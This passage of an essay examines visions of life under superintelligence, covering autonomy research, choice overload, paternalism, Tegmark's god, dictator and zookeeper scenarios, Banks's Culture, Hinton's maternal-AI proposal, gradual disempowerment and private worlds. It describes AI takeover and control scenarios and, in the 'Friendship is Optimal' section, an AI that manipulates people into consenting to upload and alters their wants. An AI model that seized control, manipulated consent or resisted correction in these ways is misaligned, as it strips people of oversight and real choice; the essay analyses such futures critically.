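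Autonomy seems to matter for well-being outside the West too, although critics had called it a Western value. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) asked 559 students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various customs, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, students who followed them out of conviction had higher well-being than those who followed them under pressure. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Students whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied had higher well-being, including those who said they didn't much want more autonomy.

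These surveys are good evidence against the idea that only Westerners benefit from autonomy, but weaker evidence that autonomy causes well-being. Each participant reported both at the same time, and being cheerful may make people feel freer. The participants were also all students, who are probably more alike across countries than the general populations are.

In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999), children aged seven to nine in San Francisco solved word puzzles chosen by themselves, by the experimenter or, they were told, by their mothers. White American children did best and kept playing longest when they had chosen for themselves. Children of Chinese and Japanese descent did best when they thought their mothers had chosen. Self-determination theory can explain this, since a child may wholeheartedly accept her mother's choice. But this explanation implies that people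 can feel autonomous without choosing for themselves. A superintelligence that everyone trusted like a mother could therefore satisfy the theory's need for autonomy while making every decision. Its people would still have no autonomy in the sense used earlier, which requires that their choices make a difference.

### Too many options

Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) argues that a designer who gives people more options does not always give them more control. An ideally rational person could ignore an inferior option, but real people spend effort comparing options and regret the ones they pass up. Someone who orders one dessert from a menu of fourteen passes up thirteen others. A luxury car that seemed splendid beside a plain one seems slow next to a Ferrari and wasteful of fuel next to a Prius.

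An option can do harm even if nobody takes it. Yudkowsky describes a computer game in which the player can always see, out of the corner of the eye, a corridor that leads past every enemy to the goal. A player who refuses to use it may still find the fights less exciting. One reader recognised this from *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, in which ventilation shafts bypass nearly every obstacle. Another felt it in *Skyrim*, where he was always tempted to lower the difficulty after losing a companion.

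Yudkowsky also recalled an experiment in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests, supposedly because willpower runs down with use. But when 23 laboratories tested the idea on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found almost no effect.

The best-known evidence for choice overload is a jam-tasting experiment in a Californian grocery. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a table that alternated between 24 jams and 6. The large display stopped 60% of the people who passed it, and the small one stopped 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Although fewer people stopped at the small display, 31 of the 260 who passed it bought jam, while only 4 of the 242 who passed the large one did.

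Later experiments often failed to find a similar effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The average effect of more options was almost zero, although the results varied widely. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) looked for a pattern in that variation across 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that large selections cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult, when people don't know what they want, and when they intend to choose rather than browse.

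The two analyses are compatible, since an average of zero can hide harm in some cases and benefit in others. The second needs more caution because it sorted the studies after their results were known. One of Yudkowsky's readers had noticed something similar in himself. He enjoyed choosing most when he had many options and nearly all were clearly bad.

Choosing how to live for a thousand years would meet all four of Chernev's conditions for choice overload, so the problem might matter more in utopia than in a supermarket. That is a reason to arrange the options well and let people ask for a shorter list, but a poor reason to remove options from someone who wants them. Being confused by the options is unpleasant, but people wouldn't necessarily be better off if an AI chose for them.

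### When people predictably harm themselves

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The case for it is strongest when people fail by their own standards. In a 2015 survey by the American public health agency, 68% of adult smokers wanted to stop, and about 7% had recently succeeded. A designer that removed cigarettes would be helping most smokers break a habit they want to break. *Harmful Options* extends the argument to a superintelligence that knows for certain that someone will choose badly, in which case it is hard to see the kindness in offering the choice.

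In "Devil's Offers", also from December 2008, Yudkowsky finds this danger in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. When Phaethon comes of age, he gets access to the full powers of the Sophotechs, the superintelligent machines that serve his society. His father, Helion, warns him that the machines will feed any vice he has, and that everyone will stand by while he destroys himself, because no peaceful activity is forbidden. A man can delete his own judgement in one bad evening, and nobody may then restore it without his consent.

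Long lives make such offers much more dangerous. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance each day of giving in to a temptation with irreversible results. About 3.6% of people would give in within a hundred years, 31% within a thousand, and 97% within ten thousand. The freedom to refuse is therefore much less reassuring when people have to refuse every day for thousands of years, though the daily risk may change and people may grow wiser.

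Yudkowsky proposes making dangerous options hard to reach. Phaethon could still rewire his brain, but he would have to study neuroscience and build the tools himself, and for the most dangerous changes he would also have to make the discoveries himself. By the time he could do it, he would probably understand why he shouldn't. *31 Laws of Fun* compares this to putting harder locks on more dangerous options. Gravity already works this way. Anyone who studies hard enough can build a spaceship and leave the atmosphere, but a six-year-old can't do it in an hour with string and cardboard.

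Obstacles to suicide save lives. Household gas in Britain was once poisonous, and in the early 1960s it accounted for over 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually replaced it with a safer gas for reasons unrelated to suicide. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) reported that suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Many people evidently survived a crisis because they no longer had this method at hand, and nobody had to watch them or judge whether they were competent.

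Yudkowsky's lock is strange, though, because it tests whether someone is clever, and a brilliant neuroscientist can be in despair. It would also keep out a patient who has good reasons to change her brain but no talent for science. To make it work, a designer might have to suppress textbooks, as Yudkowsky suggests, which would limit what everyone may know to protect a few people. A waiting period would be fairer. If Phaethon had to ask for the change on the first of every month for five years, he couldn't make it because of one bad evening, but he could still make it if he kept wanting it.

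People can also choose their own restrictions. One reader pointed out that characters in Wright's novel can sign contracts appointing someone to keep them from addictions, by force if necessary. Another replied that a person can cancel the contract first. That is a flaw in the contract, which a delay before cancellation would mostly fix. Many gamblers already restrict themselves in a similar way by asking casinos to refuse them entry.

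The paternalist has a good case for delaying choices that someone would regret and could never undo, and for making them harder to carry out. That case gets weaker as the damage becomes smaller or easier to repair. A man who spends ten years on a bad novel has harmed himself in a sense, but a designer that steered him away from writing it would harm him more.

### Support without a fixed idea of the good life

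Current AI systems face a mild version of this problem whenever a user wants something that isn't good for her. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose in *Positive Alignment* that developers should not only prevent harm but also build systems that help people flourish. They compare this to the change in psychology, which focused on illness for most of the twentieth century before it also studied what makes lives go well. They note that a model can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or give them quick answers instead of helping them understand.

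Any such proposal needs some idea of what flourishing is. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theory, in which a good life consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, having a list of goods such as friendship and achievement, or exercising virtues. They decline to choose one. They expect the ingredients of flourishing to vary with culture and circumstances, and they don't assume that humanity's values would converge on a single answer.

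The paper argues that users and communities should set the goals a system pursues for them. One person could choose a tool that only follows instructions, while another could choose a system that holds her to her long-term aims. The paper calls this relationship "scaffolded autonomy" and compares it to the one between a client and a good lawyer, who knows more than the client and may argue with her but leaves the final decision to her. A smoker could therefore ask a system to help her quit, but a system that decided on its own to wean her off cigarettes would be imposing its aims.

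This division is sensible, and it lets people bind themselves as the casino gamblers do. But the proposal is a research agenda, and no trial has shown that users end up freer or better off. The paper's list of neglected questions includes who specifies the values and how users meaningfully consent.

Defaults could undermine the scheme even if every user has a choice. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, though everyone had the same options as before. If most people likewise keep their AI system's default settings, its developers will have chosen users' goals for them. Developers also choose the training data before anyone uses the system. Laukkonen and colleagues want that data to include more text from different ethical traditions, so that models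 don't simply absorb the views of AI researchers in San Francisco. They also want filters that can distinguish moral depth from politeness, but someone has to decide what counts as depth.

The word "scaffolded" suggests a test that the paper doesn't propose, since builders take scaffolding down once the wall can stand. Researchers could give people such a system for a year, take it away, and see whether they now make decisions more capably than people who never had it. Given Schulz's experience in the retirement home, the researchers should tell participants at the outset when they will lose the system, and keep checking on them afterwards.

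## Living under a superior protector, ruler or keeper

People who disliked how a superintelligence ran the world might be unable to replace it, whereas a client who dislikes her lawyer's advice can find another lawyer. They might have two different complaints about living under it. One is that they have lost status, since they are no longer the most capable beings around and what they do seems minor beside what the machine does. The other is that they have lost power, since they can no longer change the arrangements they live under.

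People can lose status and power separately. A woman whose phone beats her at chess can still vote against the mayor. A king whose ministers make all the decisions has no power, although everyone still bows to him. A designer who confused the two losses might give honors to people who wanted a vote.

### A god, a dictator and a zookeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. In three of them, a superintelligence that nobody could resist looks after people, each time for a different reason.

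| | Protector god | Benevolent dictator | Zookeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine wants | Happy people who feel in control of their destiny | Happy people in many kinds of community | Its own ends, with some people kept as a curiosity |
| What people know | Many doubt that it exists | Everyone knows that it rules | People know that they are captives |
| What people may do | Live much as they would without it | Live in any of several "sectors", under strict rules | Whatever their enclosure allows |
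| Whether they can leave or change things | No, since they can't bargain with a ruler they don't know about | They can change sectors, but not the basic rules | No |
| What Tegmark counts as the drawback | To stay hidden, it permits avoidable suffering, and people have far worse technology than it could give them | People can't shape their society and have few real challenges | It meets basic needs, but people's happiness isn't its aim |

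The protector god has to let some bad things happen, because people would notice if every child with cancer recovered. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who let some ships sink so that the Germans wouldn't guess that their code was broken. Unlike the codebreakers, who were hiding from an enemy, the machine hides from the people it protects. A mother whose daughter died of a disease it could have cured would have lost her child so that other people could feel independent. Secrecy also means that nobody can tell the machine when it has made a mistake. It could avoid both problems by announcing stable rules and then leaving people alone, as Yudkowsky recommends.

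Tegmark's dictator is more honest. Its subjects live comfortably and can spend a week in a sector devoted to learning and the next in one devoted to pleasure, which is more choice than most people have now. They can't build weapons or a rival superintelligence, or have as many children as they like. They have almost no power, and some want more say in how their society works, but they keep quiet because they think challenging the machine would be suicidal.

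People could create a zookeeper AI by accident. Tegmark suggests that a machine built to keep at least a billion people safe and happy might house them in a happiness factory, supply them with drugs and virtual reality, and use the rest of the Earth for something else. Its makers would have meant well, as did the man who created Stephen Grass's genie.

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, also asked the public which of the twelve futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should control it. The published results cover the first 14,866 people to respond. Anyone could take part, and the institute advertised the survey alongside the book, so the respondents were probably far more interested in AI than most people. Collecting more answers in the same way would not correct this bias.

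In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults instead. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI, and that most opposed developing human-level systems until someone could prove them safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so the wording of its questions is worth checking. Neither survey could show how people would feel about living under a benevolent dictator, because someone who reads a one-line summary, like Yudkowsky's peasant, hears the good news about the new world and learns little about a typical day there.

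### How the Culture works

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described daily life under superior machines in far more detail in his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its starships and most of its orbiting habitats. The human inhabitants live for nearly four centuries in excellent health, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-altering drugs at will. They don't have to work, and there is no money.

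In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) ranks humans on a starship, which doesn't need them, "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He thought that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that a stable society has to balance freedom against the need to contribute something. The Culture meets this need through Contact, a branch that studies less fortunate civilisations and sometimes intervenes to help them. Few citizens join it, but its good works let the rest feel useful vicariously.

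Banks gave the inhabitants more power than Tegmark's dictator allows. Anyone may propose a vote on any issue, and every human and machine affected has one vote. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not inviting offenders to parties and by writing sarcastic articles about them. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. People who dislike the Culture may leave, though they lose its technology, and Contact watches to make sure they don't become emperors somewhere poorer. When the Culture voted on whether to go to war with the Idirans, another species, the minority declared itself neutral and broke away. Millions of ships and hundreds of habitats never fully rejoined.

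These freedoms depend on the Minds, because machines carry out most of the decisions that people vote for. The inhabitants have a great deal of influence as long as the Minds want them to have it. Banks remarks that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen when their passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The ships that broke away had Minds too, so we don't know what would have happened if every human aboard had wanted to leave and every Mind had refused.

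Banks thought conscious machines might well choose to help the civilisation that made them, particularly if their makers designed them with this in mind. The Culture's Minds are designed to enjoy existence and to want to understand the universe, and Banks expected such beings to find a galaxy full of identical machines boring. Because he built the society on the assumption that its machines would be good-natured, the novels can show what life with friendly Minds might be like, but they are not evidence that Minds would be friendly.

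### Yudkowsky's complaint about main characters

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) called Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science-fiction utopias, but argued that the Minds spoil the Culture. He compared them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Aslan gathers the army and defeats the White Witch, and the four children who supposedly save Narnia are "just along for the ride". Humans in the Culture also play small parts in a story that the Minds could complete faster without them.

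Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without Minds that take over the role of main character. An imaginary critic objects that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the critic has admitted that the Minds are a drawback people accept for the sake of the wealth, rather than part of what makes the Culture good. He also thinks that Contact cannot give the inhabitants' lives a purpose. If their lives aren't worth living without good works, it doesn't help to rescue strangers into the same kind of life, and the Minds would do the rescuing better.

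He suggests either keeping superintelligences out of the activities in which people make their own future, or creating people who don't mind being overshadowed. For people who already exist, he prefers the first option. He would like the initial superintelligence to be a very powerful process without consciousness, rather than a person. Humans could then gradually become more intelligent and decide for themselves whether to create beings like the Minds.

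Yudkowsky's complaint is mostly about status. An unconscious superintelligence might control just as much as the Minds do, and citizens can at least argue with a Mind. He would presumably reply that his machine would set the background conditions and otherwise leave people alone, so they would feel no more overshadowed by it than by gravity. That may be true of a machine that stays in the background. But Lee Sedol retired after a program beat him at Go, though hardly anyone thinks the program was conscious. Someone who hoped to be the best at something may not care whether the machine that does it instead is conscious.

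One reader replied that people need the Minds to protect them from other people. He argued that human civilisations have collapsed mainly because some of their members wanted glory and power, and that the Culture would soon have its own conquerors if nobody stopped them. Banks's Minds divert such people into elaborate games in which they can be emperors. This is a good argument for a powerful guard, but the guard doesn't have to run everything else. One of Tegmark's other futures has a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, and which otherwise interferes as little as it can. According to Conn, this would stop technological progress for ever. Even a guard with this narrower role would have to be trustworthy, since nobody could overrule it if it mistook a harmless person for a would-be tyrant.

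Another reader recalled a scene from Banks's *Look to Windward* (2000) in which the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It easily could, but it argues that this takes nothing away from him. A mountaineer who struggles to the summit may find people picnicking there who came by aircraft, but she has still climbed the mountain. This is a good reply for composers and climbers, who value doing the thing themselves, as Suits's golfer does. It works less well for a Contact agent, who cares more about saving a planet than about doing it herself.

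A third reader didn't see why he should care, since he was never going to be the main character anyway. That is true of most people, but someone with no influence on history may still care that humans together decide what happens next, just as a football fan who has never played wants her team to win the match itself rather than have a stronger team win it for them.

Robin Hanson asked why it was useful to hear Yudkowsky's intuitions when they probably differed from those of most people alive. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what else he could offer in an argument about basic preferences besides images that bring them out. The comparison to Aslan is a helpful image of this kind, but it persuades only readers who already felt that Aslan was in the way.

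### Growing into equals

Yudkowsky finds it obvious that the Culture's people should become Minds themselves over time, and several of his readers agreed. This would remove the difference in status without banning superior beings. One reader objected that among billions of people, someone will want to advance as fast as possible, and the first person to become a Mind will make everyone else's efforts as superfluous as any machine could.

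Small differences in how fast people improve become enormous over very long lives. Suppose two sisters start out equally capable, but one improves by 1% a year and the other by 2%. The faster sister is about 2.7 times as capable after a century, and about 19,000 times as capable after a thousand years. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could separate people who grow too fast from the others, or slow down the fast growers' minds. If the faster sister's mind ran at half speed, the two would stay almost equally capable, but she would experience only five hundred years while her sister experienced a thousand.

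This is clever, but it has drawbacks. The sisters could hardly hold a conversation while one was thinking at half the other's speed. One reader expected society to break up into groups that couldn't talk to each other, and thought slower people would resent being outdone by those ahead of them. Giving everyone the same improvements on the same schedule would prevent this, but the reader feared that people could then stand out only through luck or earlier fame. The sisters would also need someone to set their speeds. If a superintelligence did it, they would have equal status because it had power over both.

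### Outranked by billions

People lose status and power to each other even without a superintelligence. In *Dunbar’s Function*, also from December 2008, Yudkowsky starts from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's study of 36 primate genera, which found that those with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups. Relative neocortex size accounts for 76% of the variation in group size, and extending the relationship to humans gives groups of about 148. Yudkowsky thinks the exact figure is more or less bogus, and mentions data from the online game *World of Warcraft* in which teams were most cohesive at about 50. His argument depends only on the uncontroversial point that people now live in societies far larger than any group they could know personally.

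This affects their status because they compare themselves with the whole world. Someone who might have been the best singer in a band of hunter-gatherers now hears recordings of the best singers among billions of people. When Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) questioned 257 people at Harvard's school of public health, about half said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about how much such comparisons matter. One pointed out that people keep moving to richer countries, where they rank lower. Another knew immigrants to Canada who earned more than before but were despondent for some time because they had lost their social position.

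Yudkowsky calls a specialism natural if it would arise even if the field weren't overcrowded. Newton could specialise in physics, but a physicist today has to pick one part, because no one can master the whole. Yudkowsky supposes there are many more than fifty natural specialisms but far fewer than six billion. If so, most people can't be the best at anything unless they invent something artificial, such as playing tennis with a football.

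Smaller communities would let more people gain status. If eight billion people lived in groups of 150, there would be about 53 million groups, each with its own best cook. But the cook would gain little if her neighbours spent every evening watching a world champion on a screen, or if a superintelligence in every kitchen cooked better than she did. The groups would have to agree to keep the superintelligence out of some activities, as chess tournaments ban computer help.

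The essay also concerns people's power over those who rule them. Hunter-gatherers could talk to their leader, and if that failed, they could take their friends and find food somewhere else. An employee of a large company may not know who made a rule that harms her. A superintelligence could listen to people better than any president, since it could have a long conversation with every citizen on the same afternoon. But it could hear every complaint and still change nothing, as some managers do. If it governed everywhere, people also couldn't escape its rule by leaving.

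### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposes that people accept lower status in exchange for survival. He presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Harrison Dupré reports in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that Hinton argued intelligent AI agents will soon want to stay alive and gain more control, so people won't be able to keep them submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He told the conference, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," and he therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts.

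A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own program and delete its instinct to care for people. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton answered that a mother whose baby is crying may long for sleep, but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). This is a sound reason to expect a caring machine to go on caring, but it applies equally to a machine that cares about slightly the wrong thing. Stephen Grass's genie wanted people to be happy, and by the same reasoning it would have refused to let anyone improve its idea of happiness.

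Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, told the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. zhangxinyue (2025) quotes her as wanting "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and agency", and as saying that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Most people would probably prefer her future to his. But she describes AI as a tool, and Hinton worries that something much more intelligent than its users won't remain one. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can stay in control, since they wouldn't need an AI mother if they could.

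Harrison Dupré objects that science gives little support to an automatic maternal instinct. Many mothers don't bond immediately with a new baby, and attachment often grows with time. This objection counts more against Hinton's wording than against his proposal, which requires only that lasting care for a weaker being is possible, however it arises. If such care usually grows through experience, developers may have to raise a caring machine rather than install an instinct. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) develops this idea, arguing that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In its account, a well-raised child still cares about other people's needs after it knows more than its parents.

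No one yet knows how to do this reliably with a superintelligence (International Business Times UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, 2026). Hinton acknowledges this, and in Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

Even if machines could be made to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, people would have less control than the comparison suggests. A baby can bring its mother by crying, but she decides whether it gets milk, medicine or a clean nappy. It can't refuse a vaccination and has no say in how the household works. Babies also grow up, and most mothers hope their children will eventually manage without them. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, the machines should want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which implies that people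 would never catch up with them. An adult might be grateful to such a machine for keeping her alive and still want to choose where she lives.

### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose their power without any machine setting out to rule or care for them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and markets serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

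Strikes would put less pressure on a government that depended less on taxing workers. Suppose a government spends 100 billion a year and raises 80 billion of it by taxing people's work. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose about 40 billion and would have to negotiate. If AI companies paid 90 billion and workers paid 10 billion, the same strike would cost it 5 billion. If machines did the policing, the government would also no longer have to worry that police officers might refuse to break up the strikers' march.

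Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services. They still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and fewer and fewer people understand the resulting laws. Visitors could easily mistake this second world for a successful utopia. Its inhabitants would have no mother or zookeeper to complain to, and would keep their comforts only as long as the institutions kept providing them.

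Their main historical example is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such governments can ignore their people, and many do. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who tracked countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before the money arrived, which suggests that what people have secured before their government stops needing them matters a great deal.

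Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them, because they have votes and because younger people love their parents and expect to grow old. However, the officials, soldiers and employers they live among are human too. An AI system that allocates budgets has no parents and doesn't expect to need a pension.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this treat technology as if it alone drove history. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as mass movements against it. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, perhaps violently, before machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think companies that profit from AI will use their wealth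 to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's argument is persuasive for the years when a strike would still be disruptive, but it is less useful to people who start objecting only after that.

People who delegate a decision to a machine do not necessarily lose power, since they may be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of restoring it. Voters under an AI ruler would find the second condition hard to check. A ruler that always did what they asked might be obedient, or might never have disagreed with them about anything it considered important. Voters could learn more by occasionally overruling it where it had strongly advised against their choice and the harm would be small, for example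 by voting to build a bridge in a place it considered wrong. If the ruler never let the bridge be built, they would know it had been treating their decisions as suggestions.

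## Artificial companions and private worlds

A superintelligence could put each person in a private world, which is an environment, usually simulated, made for one person and either closed to others or filled with artificial people. It could also supply tailored companions, which are artificial partners or friends made to fit one person's wishes. Nobody would lose a vote or be rejected again. Voters who disagree about where to build a bridge have to settle the matter because they live beside the same river, but in private worlds each of them could have a separate river.

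### The volcano lair

Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) starts from a joke in an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. He takes the joke half seriously, arguing that anyone with a grand vision of the future should check that it is at least as much fun as the lair. He thinks a surprising number of visions fail this test. He objects to the catgirls, by which he means romantic partners, male or female, without consciousness.

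A friend once told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years with such partners. Yudkowsky warned him that he would get bored, and the friend replied that he would change his brain to prevent it. Two years later the friend had lost interest in the idea, though he had never met a catgirl. Yudkowsky attributes this mostly to the appeal of a vivid fantasy, so he bases his main argument on something else.

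Yudkowsky argues that brains are the most complicated things people deal with, and that love may be the most complicated way of dealing with them. It combines kindness to friends and family, bargaining with allies and sometimes outwitting opponents. Lovers also sympathise, so each smiles when the other does. If people got the pleasure of romance from something simpler, he argues, humanity would lose its most complex enjoyable activity. He fears that losing even one such value could make life sterile, as losing the capacity for boredom might.

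Complexity alone can't justify this conclusion, since divorce litigation is also complex and few people would miss it. One reader also pointed out that an artificial partner need not be easy company. A chess computer plays to win although it has no mind, and the world's best player might find it more interesting to play against than any human. A designer could likewise build a companion that argues, sulks and changes its opinions.

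In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a better reason, based on sympathy. Someone who knows that his companion feels nothing must either deceive himself into caring about a person who doesn't exist or stop minding whether anyone is there. A man whose wife has a migraine wants her pain to end, but if she were a machine that only displayed pain, he could only want the display to change.

Yudkowsky concedes that people's present love lives are unsatisfactory. Evolution gave men and women partly conflicting interests, so neither sex is well suited to making the other happy. He expects men and women, as groups, to differ in how often they want sex and in many other desires. Everyone may have an ideal partner somewhere, but other people want that partner too. He can easily imagine men and women retreating with their artificial lovers to opposite sides of the galaxy, much as Stephen Grass's genie separated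 them by force, and he finds this sad.

He would rather reduce the mismatch than let people escape from it. He guesses that a few small psychological nudges to both sexes could remove 90% of the needless frustration for much of the population. *31 Laws of Fun* states the general principle that life in a eutopia shouldn't always be easy, but shouldn't be pointlessly and hopelessly frustrating either.

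Small nudges might be enough to stop couples from quarreling. Suppose one partner wants to spend five evenings a week together and the other wants one, and that couples quarrel only when the gap is more than two evenings. If nudges move each partner's preference one evening toward the other's, the gap falls from four to two and the quarrels stop, though the partners still want different things. A tailored companion would close the whole gap, and its owner would never have to take anyone else's wishes into account.

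Nudges still alter people's minds, so they raise the same questions about consent as Pearce's better moods. Some readers suggested using AI to give dating advice or introduce people instead. That would leave everyone's desires unchanged, but it can't solve a shortage. If a hundred people each want a partner who loves sailing and only forty such partners exist, even a perfect matchmaker will leave sixty of them without one.

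Yudkowsky admits at the end of the essay that he wants humanity to stay together, at least for a while, but can't quite argue that his wish should bind someone who doesn't share it.

### Friendship and ponies

Iceman's story "Friendship is Optimal", published online in 2012, follows an AI that persuades people into private worlds one at a time. According to TV Tropes' page on the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, a cartoon about magical ponies. Hanna, who runs the games studio, builds an AI in the form of the cartoon's Princess Celestia and gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". She believes the work is urgent because other people may build something worse. One depressed programmer does accidentally create an AI that plans to release a plague to fix every human face in a smile.

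Celestia invents a way to move a person's mind into the game permanently, which destroys the body. Hanna's rules forbid it to coerce anyone or to upload or alter a mind without consent, but the consent only has to be spoken or written, and the person doesn't have to understand it or be sober. Celestia gets an executive named Lars drunk before persuading him to upload. He spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that Celestia could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it. When he demands to know why it didn't arrange for him to want the change, Celestia stares at him until he realises that it just has.

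The uploaded people live in "shards", environments that Celestia designs around each person. A few shards connect, and David, who was lonely and unlucky in love before he uploaded, can sometimes reach his friend James's coffee shop from his own shard. David's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion, while Lars's has nearly a hundred. Celestia creates most of a shard's inhabitants to suit the human who lives there, and these inhabitants are happy with their lives. Civilisation on Earth declines as people upload. After the last human on Earth dies, Celestia turns the planet into computing equipment and then does the same to other worlds, killing any aliens that don't meet its definition of a human.

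Celestia can separate people without wanting them to be lonely. Suppose Nora likes quiet evenings and her brother Tom likes parties. If they share a house, the best arrangement gives each of them a satisfaction of 7 out of 10. If each has a private world and an artificial sibling with matching tastes, they both reach 9. Their combined satisfaction rises from 14 to 18, so a machine that maximizes total satisfaction will separate them unless missing each other lowers the new total by more than four points.

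Many siblings would miss each other that much, and a machine that followed their present values would then keep them together. Celestia could instead persuade them both not to mind being separated and get the full 18, because its rules require only that they agree.

*MLP*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, reports that readers split fairly evenly between calling the result a utopia and a horrifying dystopia, and that a typical reader thought it would be hell but still better than our world. A post also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for another science-fiction setting, calls Iceman's humans absurdly lucky compared with most people who build gods by accident, since they survive and get what they value, but favors tighter rules on consent.

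Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to the dangers of AI. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), he argued that no existing system resembled Celestia, because none had a single goal that it pursued in ways its makers would reject. The AI agents that later deleted a company's data were doing jobs for their users, not remaking the world to fit one phrase. The story is more useful for working out what would be missing from a world that gave people what they wanted.

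### Three different losses

Nora could lose contact with reality, contact with other conscious beings, or a world she shares with other people. A designer could take away any one of these and leave the other two.

| Where someone lives | Contact with physical reality | Other conscious beings | A world in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation that all of humanity shares | No | Yes | Yes |
| A private simulation with conscious ponies | No | Yes | No |
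| A real island with unconscious companions | Yes | No | Only when its owner goes out |
| A tank that gives one person experiences | No | No | No |

The shared simulation seems the least worrying of these. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real digital objects and that people can live meaningful lives among them. If Nora gives Tom a simulated bicycle and he rides it to see her, the gift and the visit really happened. People in such a world would depend on whoever runs the computers, much as most people already depend on whoever runs the power stations.

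A shared world is easy to overlook because everyone has one now. Nora can plant a tree that Tom will sit under, and they can argue about last night's match because they both saw it. In her private world she could win an election or save a city without affecting anyone outside it. She could also hold a false belief for a thousand years without meeting anyone who had a reason to doubt it. One of Yudkowsky's readers expected politics, religion and food to divide people as easily as romance, until every mind had its own echo chamber.

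Another reader wasn't worried, because anyone who got tired of a lair could fly out and meet someone else who had got tired too. But that depends on how many others are out at the same time. If two old friends each leave their lairs on one day in a hundred, chosen at random, they will both be out about once every twenty-seven years. They could arrange a date in advance if they could send each other messages and still remembered to. So even someone who never enters a private world can lose much of the common one when everybody else moves away.

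### Nozick's experience machine

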